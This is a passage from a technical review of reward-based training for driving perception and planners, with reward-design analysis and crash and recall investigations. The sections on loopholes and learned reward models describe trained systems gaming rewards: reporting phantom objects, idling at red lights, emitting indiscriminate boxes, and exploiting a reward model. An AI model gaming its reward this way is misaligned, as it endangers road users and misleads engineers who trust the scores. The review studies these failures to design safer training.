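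As a rough check, the researchers tried 35 combinations of the 70 percent threshold and the size of the encoder's updates. Average accuracy ranged from 35.25 to 37.21 percent. All 35 did better than the model whose encoder learned from final answers, but ten did worse than the model with the frozen encoder. The evidence against training the encoder on final answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that training it with a separate reward works better than freezing it.

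Part of the gain over GRPO could also come from the choice of problems. The new method skips problems whose 12 answers are all right or all wrong, since these provide no signal. Such problems made up 41 percent of the groups in the GRPO run. But another training method that also skips them reached only 35.22 percent, and adding the encoder's own reward raised this to 36.92 percent. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the full method also beat GRPO, by 44.03 to 41.98 percent.

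The choice of questions mattered about as much as the choice of signal. Earlier instructions allowed questions about details the solution did not need, and average accuracy with them was 36.04 percent, hardly better than with a frozen encoder. This supports the idea behind danger-weighted losses, that perception training should focus on what the task requires. But someone then has to label the facts the task depends on, just as Fan and colleagues needed corrected boxes from the simulator.

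None of this work concerns vehicle safety. Each problem has one image and one final answer, so a misreading can't change the next image. In driving, the return is a noisier signal, so it is probably even harder to tell which part of the system was at fault.

### What large driving systems do

Developers of large driving systems also had to choose which weights a reward should change. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AutoDrive-P3, a vision-language model that plans a car's path. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model in the CARLA simulator. *Apollo World* is a simulator from Baidu, and NVIDIA offers AlpaGym, a toolkit for training driving models in closed loop.

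| System | Weights the reward changes | What the encoder reads |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDrive-P3 | The vision-language model, without specifying whether this includes the image encoder | Video from one or three cameras |
| CLEAR | A small network that adjusts the planned path and speed | Images from one camera |
| Apollo World | The parts that choose the movements of simulated road users | Past movements, maps and a grid of obstacles |
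| AlpaGym | Not specified | Simulated camera images |

None of these projects has published a comparison of frozen, blocked and joint training of perception.

AutoDrive-P3 lists the boxes of the important objects, predicts what each object will do, and then outputs a path for the car. Each of these three steps has its own reward. The perception reward is the average overlap of the matched boxes multiplied by the average of precision and recall. The planning reward falls as the path gets farther from the one the human driver took.

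Training rewards formatting, perception, prediction and planning separately, but then adds the rewards with weights of 1, 2, 2 and 5 and calculates one advantage for the whole response. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for perception, 0.8 for prediction and 0.2 for a path that is 2.2 metres off. Another scores 0.3 for perception, 0.2 for prediction and 0.9 for a path that is only 0.2 metres off. If both have the right format, their totals are 5.4 and 6.5, so training favours the second response, including its worse boxes. Cho and colleagues describe this problem, though the perception reward makes it less severe here.

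Ye and colleagues compared three ways of training the model on nuScenes.

| Training | Perception score | Prediction score | Plans that collide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Labelled examples, then planning reward only | – | – | 0.12 |
| Labelled examples, then all rewards | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

With all the rewards, perception was far better than with labelled examples only, and collisions were half as common as with the planning reward alone. The third version adds the perception and prediction rewards together, so it does not show the effect of each. The second row lacks the scores that would have shown whether a reward for planning alone improves perception.

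The collisions are also rare. For three-second plans, the rate was 0.24 percent with the planning reward alone and 0.15 percent with all the rewards, or roughly 14 and 9 of the 6,000 test frames. If the two versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. The test was open loop, and both it and the planning reward used recorded drives.

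CLEAR trains on closed-loop returns but leaves perception unchanged. Its model first learned to imitate expert driving from about 3.1 million examples. Shi and colleagues then froze the image encoder and the language model and trained a small network to adjust the target speed and the sideways position of four points on the path. The reward rises with progress along the route and falls for infractions, and a serious infraction, such as a collision, ends the run.

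On 36 long CARLA routes, reward training raised the share completed successfully from 0 to 25 percent and CARLA's Driving Score from 18.4 to 39.9. The encoder was unchanged, so the original image features already contained useful information that the imitation-trained planner was not using well. The score of 39.9 was reached with 100 million simulation steps. With 10 million, the score was 12.7, lower than before reward training. By comparison, Fan and colleagues used 10,000 images.

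These results do not show that freezing is better. Shi and colleagues froze the large networks because they lacked the computing power to train them. The car still failed on three quarters of the routes, and the experiment does not separate failures of perception from failures of planning.

On a second benchmark of 220 short routes, CLEAR was compared with SimLingo, an earlier imitation-trained model whose design it follows. With the same underlying vision-language model, CLEAR did better at overtaking (66.0 against 57.0 percent) and giving way (69.0 against 53.3), but worse at emergency braking (83.4 against 88.3) and obeying traffic signs (67.9 against 82.5). Reward training did not change the image encoder's weights, so damage to the encoder can't explain the lower scores. The new policy may have learned to respond less to signs, or CLEAR's own imitation-trained model may already have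 been weaker than SimLingo. Scores from just before reward training would distinguish these explanations.

Apollo World's frozen encoders provide little evidence about perception because they read structured data the simulator already has on road users' positions and movements, rather than camera images or laser scans. The reward also trains the simulated road users, not the car under test. It lowered their collision rate from 1.51 to 0.60 percent, while their average distance from the recorded paths rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. The simulator can generate camera images and laser scans for a driving system, but Baidu has so far used it for testing and leaves training the driving system to future work.

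RAD (2025) trains a driving policy with reinforcement learning in scenes reconstructed from real streets, which look more realistic than those in a hand-built simulator. It builds these scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents each scene as many soft, coloured blobs. Shi and colleagues describe RAD only briefly and do not say whether its reward changes the image encoder.

AlpaGym also trains in reconstructed scenes. Its example reward gives credit for progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and a small amount for distance from the recorded path. The toolkit currently supports one model, Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists 8.2 billion parameters for the model's vision-language part and 2.3 billion for the part that produces the path. Training only the path-producing part would be much like CLEAR's approach, while training both would let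 the reward change perception. NVIDIA's guide to the toolkit does not specify which parts the reward updates and reports no driving results from before or after training.

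## Reward design: what arguments and tests show can go wrong

A safety reward has to combine crashes, near misses, delays and discomfort into one number, and a model trained on that number will learn to exploit any mistake in it. Most of the evidence comes from planners, because far more groups have used rewards to train planners than to train perception components. For detectors, several of the problems below are so far supported only by argument.

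### Adding unlike quantities

Fan and colleagues add four scores with different units: squared speed for a collision, metres for missing clearance, metres per second squared for needless braking, and a unitless ratio for lost progress, so their relative weight depends on the choice of units. If speed were in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, the collision score would be about 13 times as large and the clearance score would stay the same.

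If a car hits a pedestrian at 2 metres per second and stops, the collision adds 4 to the total and the missing clearance adds about 1. Braking at 3 m/s² for two seconds on a clear road adds 60, so needless braking scores 12 times worse than hitting the pedestrian. At 15 metres per second, the collision scores worse, because a single time step of contact adds 225. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the braking and progress rules together never made up more than 6 percent of a detector's total.

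The method uses the total only to set how strongly the program corrects a wrong box, so poorly balanced weights would direct the corrections to the wrong mistakes. The paper tests no other weights, so we don't know how much this affected the detector.

Problems with reward design are well documented for planners. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail.

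| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward prescribe a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes in at least 13 of 19 publications |
| Does a crash score worse than staying parked? | No for 7 of the 9 rewards tested |
| Does the reward require an acceptable crash rate? | No for all 9 |
| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | One mild case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
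| Does the reward leave out something important? | No count |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers adjust it until training worked? | Yes for all 8 groups that described their process |
| Is the published description complete? | No for 9 of 10 publications |

The second check is whether a car that never leaves its parking space scores better than one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Fan and colleagues' rules pass this check for fast crashes but can fail it for slow ones, because the penalties for standing still on a clear road can add up to 100 in ten seconds, while the penalty for a crash at walking pace is about 5.

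The third check is to calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. Suppose a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 100, staying parked earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns −10. The two options are equal at ten crashes per completed trip, or one crash every 6 kilometres. For the break-even rate to be one crash per million kilometres, a crash would have to earn about −10 million.

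Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A huge crash penalty can also teach the car not to move. Early in training, when the car still crashes often, that may be the best policy it can find. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy or raising the penalty gradually. Fine-tuning a detector already trained on labels follows the first suggestion.

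They also propose expressing every outcome in money, so no weights are needed. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. Three years after their study, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still listed the weighting of objectives among the main problems and noted the lack of frameworks for validating rewards.

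### Ranking rules instead of adding them

Fan and colleagues left out the priorities that rulebooks originally had. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks for self-driving cars at nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-priority rule it breaks less severely. If avoiding collisions has higher priority than staying in lane, a car may cross a double line to avoid a collision, no matter how far it crosses.

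Some rules can remain unranked relative to each other, which leaves the choice to the developer. Censi and colleagues allow weighted sums only for rules of equal rank.

A weighted sum of graded scores cannot give one score strict priority over another. If the weight on collisions is 1,000, an increase of 0.001 in the collision score lowers the total reward by 1 point, and a comfort gain worth 2 points outweighs it. A larger weight reduces the increase in collision score that a given comfort gain can offset, but never to zero.

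Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, found a reward that preserves the ranking when each rule simply counts as kept or broken. For N rules in order of importance, it is

R = Σᵢ [ a^(N−i+1) step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ]

Here ρᵢ is positive when the car follows rule i and negative when it breaks it, step(ρᵢ) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and a is slightly above 2. With three rules and a = 2.01, the weights are 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0, so each rule outweighs all the lower-priority rules combined. With ten rules, the top weight is over 1,000.

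The severity of a breach affects only the last term of the reward, which weights all rules equally. If two paths both lead to a collision, a smoother ride can therefore offset a harder impact. The reward also has many local maxima. Veer and colleagues address this by comparing 7,776 candidate paths and then refining the best one, but a detector has no such short list of possible outputs. A policy gradient could use the reward without its derivatives, but the large weights on the top rules would add noise that hides the effects of the lower ones.

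*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) points out that strict ranking can also make a car stand still for a negligible gain in clearance, because clearance ranks above progress. The paper's method estimates the future reward for each objective separately. It then goes down the ranking and discards actions that are worse than another by more than a set tolerance, leaving lower objectives to decide among the rest.

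They tested it at CARLA intersections not used in training, with three training runs per method. These are the results in the heaviest traffic.

| Way of combining the objectives | Runs with a collision (%) | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 53.8 | 43.4 |
| Weighted sum, several networks combined | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Separate estimates, then averaged | 60.4 | 39.1 |
| Ranking, tolerance 0.4 | 51.2 | 45.5 |
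| Ranking, tolerance 0.2 | 35.3 | 63.7 |

Ranking helped a lot at the lower tolerance but hardly at all at the higher one, so engineers who switch to ranking still need to tune the tolerance carefully. The success rate with a weighted sum also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The method chooses among a fixed set of target speeds and lane positions, so it would not carry over directly to a detector, which has an enormous number of possible outputs.

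*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses a simpler compromise, scaling each objective to between 0 and 1 and weighting it by its priority. This puts the objectives on a common scale but doesn't resolve the trade-offs between ranks. The ranking can also come from data. *ScenicRules* (2026) starts from an initial order and swaps pairs of rule groups as long as this improves agreement with human judgements.

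Many recent planners use multiplication instead. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, give the formula for the PDM score (PDMS), which NAVSIM uses:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. All lie between 0 and 1. A plan with 80 percent progress and full marks on everything else scores 0.92, while the same plan with a collision scores 0. Good progress therefore can't make up for a crash, but a light bump and a fatal impact both score 0.

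The score can also change sharply with small changes in the plan. In *GWMDriveVLA*, a benchmark of driving models, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found scenes in which a model's best and worst plans were within 1 metre of each other but scored at least 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. These scenes made up only 1.2 percent of the test but accounted for 42 percent of the gain from using the true outcome to pick the best of six plans. In training, such jumps make the reward for nearly identical plans very noisy.

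### Phantom objects and other loopholes

A detector could lower the risk of collision by reporting objects that do not exist. Under the collision and clearance rules alone, a stationary car scores zero, because both the impact speed and the required clearance are zero. A detector could therefore get a perfect score by reporting a pedestrian in front of the bumper in every frame, which would keep the car stationary.

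*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of this problem, in which two rewards are "hackable" if some change of policy increases the expected return under one and decreases it under the other. Few practical rewards would be unhackable by this definition, so it matters a lot whether training actually finds such a change.

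Fan and colleagues' rules on needless braking and progress penalize phantom objects. A phantom that causes one second of braking at 3 m/s² on a clear road adds 30 to the total for the braking and up to 20 for lost progress. In the earlier example, missing a pedestrian for half a second raised the total from about 29 to 302. With these numbers, reporting a doubtful object lowers the expected total if there is more than about a 15 percent chance that it is a real pedestrian. That threshold may be reasonably cautious, but it follows from the arbitrary units.

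The two rules also leave gaps:

- They apply only when the road is clear. Suppose the car follows another at 15 metres per second, with the braking rates and time buffer used earlier. The required clearance is 14 metres, but the road does not count as clear until the gap exceeds 31 metres. Up to that point, phantom objects can slow the car at no cost.
- The collision rule counts only objects ahead. If a phantom makes the car brake and another vehicle hits it from behind, the collision score stays at zero.

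In Fan and colleagues' version, training reinforces only correct boxes, which removes the most direct way for a detector to learn to detect phantom objects. An ordinary policy gradient lacks this protection. No driving experiment has clearly shown this kind of reward gaming, although Tan and colleagues' 2022 detector became slightly less precise when trained with rules that did not penalize stopping.

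*VLM-R1* (2025) reports that a vision-language model trained to maximize mean average precision (mAP), a reward based on labels, began to output large numbers of indiscriminate boxes and did worse on test benchmarks. Average precision allows this because extra boxes ranked below all the correct ones do not lower it. A penalty for surplus boxes largely stopped the behaviour.

Planners have also learned to exploit flaws in driving rewards. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained planners with a popular reward from Roach, an earlier system. It adds terms for speed, position and heading, based on what a simple rule-based planner would do. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car earns the full speed reward at every step. Some planners learned to stay put when the light turned green and wait for the next red. Many eventually stopped doing this but still approached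 green lights unusually slowly.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with a much simpler one:

reward = route completed in this step × penalty factors − terminal penalty

The penalty factors are 1 in normal driving and lower for minor breaches such as speeding. A collision ends the run. The total reward is limited because the car can complete each route only once, so it gets no reward for waiting and would get none for stopping at phantom objects. Driving very slowly loses less reward than stopping, because only the discount factor favours speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, progress delayed by 100 steps is worth 37 percent of its original value.

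The comparison below shows CARLA's Driving Score, averaged over five training runs. The batch size is the number of simulation steps used for each network update.

| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (complex) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (simple) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The simple and complex rewards did about equally well, each at its better batch size, so the table doesn't show that simple rewards are better in general. The detailed hints in the complex reward helped with small batches. With large batches, training on the complex reward got stuck on a policy that barely drove but still scored well on position and heading. The simple reward's advantage is that it works with large batches, which make it practical to train on far more data. Its score reached 64 with 300 million simulation steps.

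Training perception with such a reward could take a lot of compute, because the simulator would have to render camera images. Jaeger and colleagues avoided rendering by giving their planner the true positions of all objects. Fan and colleagues trained on 10,000 images, about 30,000 times fewer than the planner's training steps, and relied on detailed corrections from the simulator.

A simple reward also helped a model that predicts bounding boxes. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) first used a reward with six terms and 15 adjustable numbers. The terms partly cancelled each other out, and training was unstable. Rewarding only box overlap and correct formatting solved the problem.

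### Boxes that fit only one controller

A detector trained only on driving outcomes is rewarded for whatever output makes the controller behave well, which may not match what is there. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its brakes respond half a second after the command, a delay the controller does not account for. The controller commands braking 12.5 metres from a pedestrian, but the car needs 17.5 metres to stop. A detector that reports every pedestrian 5 metres too close would make the car stop in time, so it would earn more reward than an accurate one.

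This would complicate testing, because the detector would score worse against labels as the car became safer. Engineers would have to test the detector and controller together in closed loop, and again after any change to either. Fremont and colleagues' method of replacing the network's estimates with the true values would make this car hit pedestrians, but it would at least reveal the controller fault that the detector had been masking.

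Anything else that uses the boxes would get false information. A separate emergency brake that allows for its own delay would act 5 metres too early, and a log of the drive would show pedestrians in the wrong places. If engineers corrected the controller, the car would stop 5 metres short until they retrained the detector. Even with the old controller, a 5-metre offset would be too small at 20 metres per second, because the car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond.

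Training on system-level objectives could shift a detector's boxes consistently in one direction, but this has not been shown. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy but did not check for such a shift. There is some evidence from related components. In DiffStack, the prediction network's probabilities became far less realistic after training on planning and control losses alone. Jahncke and Betz kept an unaltered copy of their network because they expected the retrained one to output false positions.

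The usual remedy is to keep a label loss alongside the reward. Suppose the driving cost is (δ − 5)², where δ is how many metres too close the detector reports a pedestrian, and the label loss is λδ². The sum is lowest at

δ = 5 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the boxes are 2.5 metres off, and with λ = 4 they are 1 metre off. The label loss reduces the drift but does not eliminate it, and it removes part of the driving benefit. An average over all objects can also hide the drift. If only 2 percent of pedestrians affect the controller, an error of 5 metres on them raises the average error by 0.1 metres.

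Training on both is common, but an extra loss protects only what it measures. Fu and colleagues kept a small imitation term in the reinforcement learning stage of their planner, and the ride still became less smooth. Shang and colleagues combined imitation and safety by multiplication. Their training target for each candidate path is proportional to

(similarity to the human path)^w₁ × PDMS^w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are constants. A path with a safety score of zero gets a probability of zero, however human it looks. A detector could use the same form with the label as the veto, so that the reward only decides among boxes that are already accurate. Another option is to give the planner the tuned boxes and everything else the output of the original detector, at the cost of running a second network or at least a second output layer.

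### What the reward leaves out

Fan and colleagues' rules cover only objects ahead in the same lane. In clear weather, their detector trained on these rules was less accurate on other objects than the one trained on the perception reward. Those other objects can quickly become dangerous. Suppose a pedestrian 2 metres from the lane walks toward it at 1.5 metres per second, while the car is 40 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. When the pedestrian enters the lane, the car is 20 metres away and needs 28 metres to stop comfortably.

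Detecting the pedestrian on the pavement would earn no reward, because the controller ignores everyone outside the lane. So besides changing the rules, either the controller has to react to people near the lane or a label loss has to maintain accuracy on them. Under Lyssenko and colleagues' reachable sets, this pedestrian would count as a risk from the start.

Work on planners provides direct evidence that training can worsen behavior the reward doesn't measure. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the PDM score but lowered extended comfort, a measure of smoothness that the score leaves out. Knox and colleagues had warned in 2021 that rewarding progress without including a term for passenger experience could lead to harsh acceleration.

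High rewards on clear images also do not guarantee good driving on blurred or dark ones. Fu and colleagues measured how much PDMS dropped when they blurred or darkened the images, testing three released models before and after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the average drop shrank from 2.49 to 1.44 points for Qwen-Drive, hardly changed for ReCogDrive (2.02 to 1.94) and grew from 1.27 to 1.87 for NoRD. Training their own planner on blurred and darkened images before reinforcement learning cut its drop from 2.20 to 0.38 without lowering its score on clear images, but standard reinforcement learning then undid part of that improvement.

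A short training run will probably contain no rare accidents, so the system may not learn to avoid them even when the reward rules cover them. Starting rollouts in dangerous situations helps only with the dangers that engineers have thought of. Jaeger and colleagues trained on seven types of dangerous scenario and did not test others.

### Flaws in the simulator

A system can also learn to exploit features of the simulator that real roads lack. In CARLA, traffic lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so waiting for the next red light earned more reward. CARLA also counts a crash against the car when another vehicle runs a red light and hits it from behind. Jaeger and colleagues list such crashes as one of the two main ways their planner fails. A detector trained on that signal could be penalized for a crash that no detection would have prevented.

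Scores also depend on how simulated traffic behaves. On nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives, other vehicles can either replay their recorded movements or react to the car. When they reacted, the score of an imitation-trained planner called Diffusion Planner fell from 89.6 to 82.7, while CaRL's fell only from 91.3 to 90.6. Even the recorded human drives dropped from 93.5 to 80.3, because the other vehicles no longer behaved as they had for the human driver.

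The scoring program can cause failures even if no policy has learned to exploit it. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) traces one failure in NAVSIM to how it calculates scores.

For detectors, the main worry is that they may rely on details specific to simulated images. A network could learn to recognise the 50 pedestrian models in Fan and colleagues' simulation by how they are rendered. Their test used a new map but the same simulator, so it could not have revealed this problem. No experiment has shown that it happened. Testing on real recordings or in a second simulator would be a reasonable check.

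### Learned reward models

Some researchers train a model to judge driving rather than writing the rules themselves. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language model with a billion parameters that scores a planned path from a front camera image. Once trained, the model needs no object labels, so it could in principle score driving on real roads. Driving datasets contain few failures, so the researchers added unsafe paths from planners and from a collection of other drives.

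On 5,000 test samples, the model was right 80.6 percent of the time about whether a path would cause a collision and 81.2 percent of the time about whether it stayed on the drivable area. Its judgements of legality agreed 97.6 percent of the time with those of a larger vision-language model, which supplied the reference answers.

A 20 percent error rate is a problem when collisions are rare. Suppose 2 percent of a planner's paths lead to a collision and the model misclassifies 20 percent of both the colliding paths and the safe ones. About 92 percent of its collision warnings would then be false, and training would mostly teach the planner to avoid false warnings.

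The model still provided a useful signal for three planners.

| Planner | PDMS before → after | Collision score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 80.8 → 82.2 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 85.6 → 86.8 | 98.3 → 98.4 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 89.1 → 90.7 | 97.2 → 98.2 |

For the first two planners, nearly all the improvement came from progress and staying on the road, with little or no change in collisions.

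A policy trained for long enough may also find the model's mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to assemble a nut, and a general vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded. The model often reported success too early. During training, the predicted reward rose, but the robot never learned the task.

A reward model that uses only camera images may also miss the same objects as the detector it is used to train. If fog hides a pedestrian from both, the reward model would not penalize the detector's miss. Rules based on the simulator's true positions do not have this problem. Knox and colleagues add that engineers can't fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the correct reward. They suggest that their own checks could at least partly evaluate it.

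## Crash investigations and trials on real vehicles

Nearly all the evidence on training perception for safety comes from simulators. Jahncke and Betz drove a model car on two real tracks, and the JESSI paper describes trials on two real robots but doesn't report success rates. None of these studies put such a network in a full-size car. Crash investigations and recall filings show how perception errors cause harm on real roads, but they rarely describe how a company trained its detector.

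### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own sensors and software. An employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

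The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. A vehicle, for example, would normally continue along its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

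| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
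| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it discarded the history that showed her walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it predicted in both cases that she would stay out of the car's path.

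The wrong labels were perception errors, but the software was designed to discard an object's history when its label changed. A classification loss would have treated a steady label of "bicycle" as just as wrong, yet that label would have preserved the record of her sideways movement. That might not have been enough, because the software also assumed that bicycles follow their lane. Even with the correct label, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from their measured speed, and only while the label stayed the same.

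Other design choices limited braking before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. After that, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

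The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these choices mattered. At 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 50 metres away, just far enough to stop with comfortable braking of 4 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, about 22 metres remained. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but if braking could build up only at the permitted rate, the impact speed would still have been at least 50 km/h. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped much less than recognising the danger earlier, although a slower car would have given the pedestrian slightly more time to cross.

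Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Needless braking can also cause crashes. In April 2024, the robotaxi company Zoox reported to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that one of its test cars had wrongly predicted a collision and braked unnecessarily hard, and a motorcycle had hit it from behind. Fan and colleagues' collision rule leaves out crashes of this kind.

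The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Training on rollouts could have made the detector less likely to change an object's label, which was dangerous with this software. Uber instead changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Rollouts would also have needed simulated pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and the NTSB found that Uber's system design did not account for them. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

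### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software in 672 cars and described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024).

According to the filing, a collision could occur when four conditions held together:

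- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system "assigned a low damage score to the object".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The filing does not define the damage score, but presumably it estimates how much harm hitting the object would cause. Suppose a planner weighs that harm against a penalty of 5 for steering around the object. It would steer around the pole if the score were 100, but drive into it if the score were 1, which might suit a plastic bag. This would happen even if the detector were certain that the pole was there and had drawn a perfect box around it. mAP would not reveal the error, because the error would be in the damage score.

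Waymo updated the software and the maps. The Robot Report quoted the company as saying that the software update corrected the low score. Waymo has not disclosed whether the score came from a trained network or a hand-written rule.

A danger-weighted loss could repeat this mistake. If engineers used these scores as training weights, the detector would learn least about the objects whose danger they had underestimated. A simulator would record the collision whatever score the pole had, but Fan and colleagues' penalty would be small at such a low speed.

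### Recalls and investigations since 2025

The most detailed recent perception case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect conditions, such as glare, that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

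No training loss can recover what glare or fog has hidden. A perception component could still learn to signal poor visibility, and a safety objective would reward this if the car then slowed down. Tesla had been updating its check for poor visibility, and according to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering one of its questions.

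A Waymo recall in May 2026 involved a wrong response to a hazard that the car had detected, so a better detector would not have helped. On a road with a 64 km/h limit, an empty car detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down before driving in. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

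Some filings do not establish the source of the error. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Its update addressed both possible causes and also made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which lets the planner act on an uncertain detection.

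A 2025 Zoox recall concerned a car that, after stopping, could lose track of a person lying right beside it and move off. This error looks minor in a single image. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), the risk did not arise at higher speeds, partly because the car was very unlikely to lose track of someone while moving. A loss weighted by ordinary time to collision would give this person no weight, since neither the car nor the person is moving. A rollout could reveal the danger once the car moved off, provided the rollout's rules covered people beside the car.

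### Three detectors and two planners on recorded drives

In *Beyond the Benchmark* (November 2026), researchers at Toyota and the University of North Texas used data from a real vehicle to measure how much a planner benefits from better detection. They adapted three publicly released detectors to cameras that differed from those used in training. They kept the detectors' weights the same, but adjusted the images to resemble those from the original cameras and corrected the detectors' assumptions about camera height and the time between frames.

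They then passed the detections to PDM-Closed, a planner that follows hand-written rules, and to Diffusion Planner, a neural network. Each run lasted 16 seconds and succeeded if the car caused no collision, stayed on the road, broke no traffic rule and did not stall.

| Objects given to the planner | mAP for vehicles | PDM-Closed: success / collisions (%) | Diffusion Planner: success / collisions (%) |
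|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | – | 89.7 / 6.9 | 56.8 / 29.5 |
| StreamPETR, released | 0.029 | 71.4 / 25.8 | 48.0 / 38.3 |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9 / 15.2 | 60.7 / 25.8 |
| Sparse4D v3, released | 0.346 | 79.9 / 17.0 | 56.1 / 31.0 |
| Sparse4D v3, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5 / 15.2 | 58.0 / 27.3 |
| Autoware detector, released | 0.204 | 76.3 / 19.9 | 59.4 / 26.9 |
| Autoware detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4 / 12.7 | 58.9 / 27.2 |

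With PDM-Closed, adaptation reduced the collision rate for all three detectors, by 1.8 to 10.6 percentage points. The car still collided about twice as often as when the planner was given the true objects. The detector with the lowest mAP after adaptation led to the fewest collisions, although mAP correlated strongly with safety in the CARLA comparison of 16 detectors.

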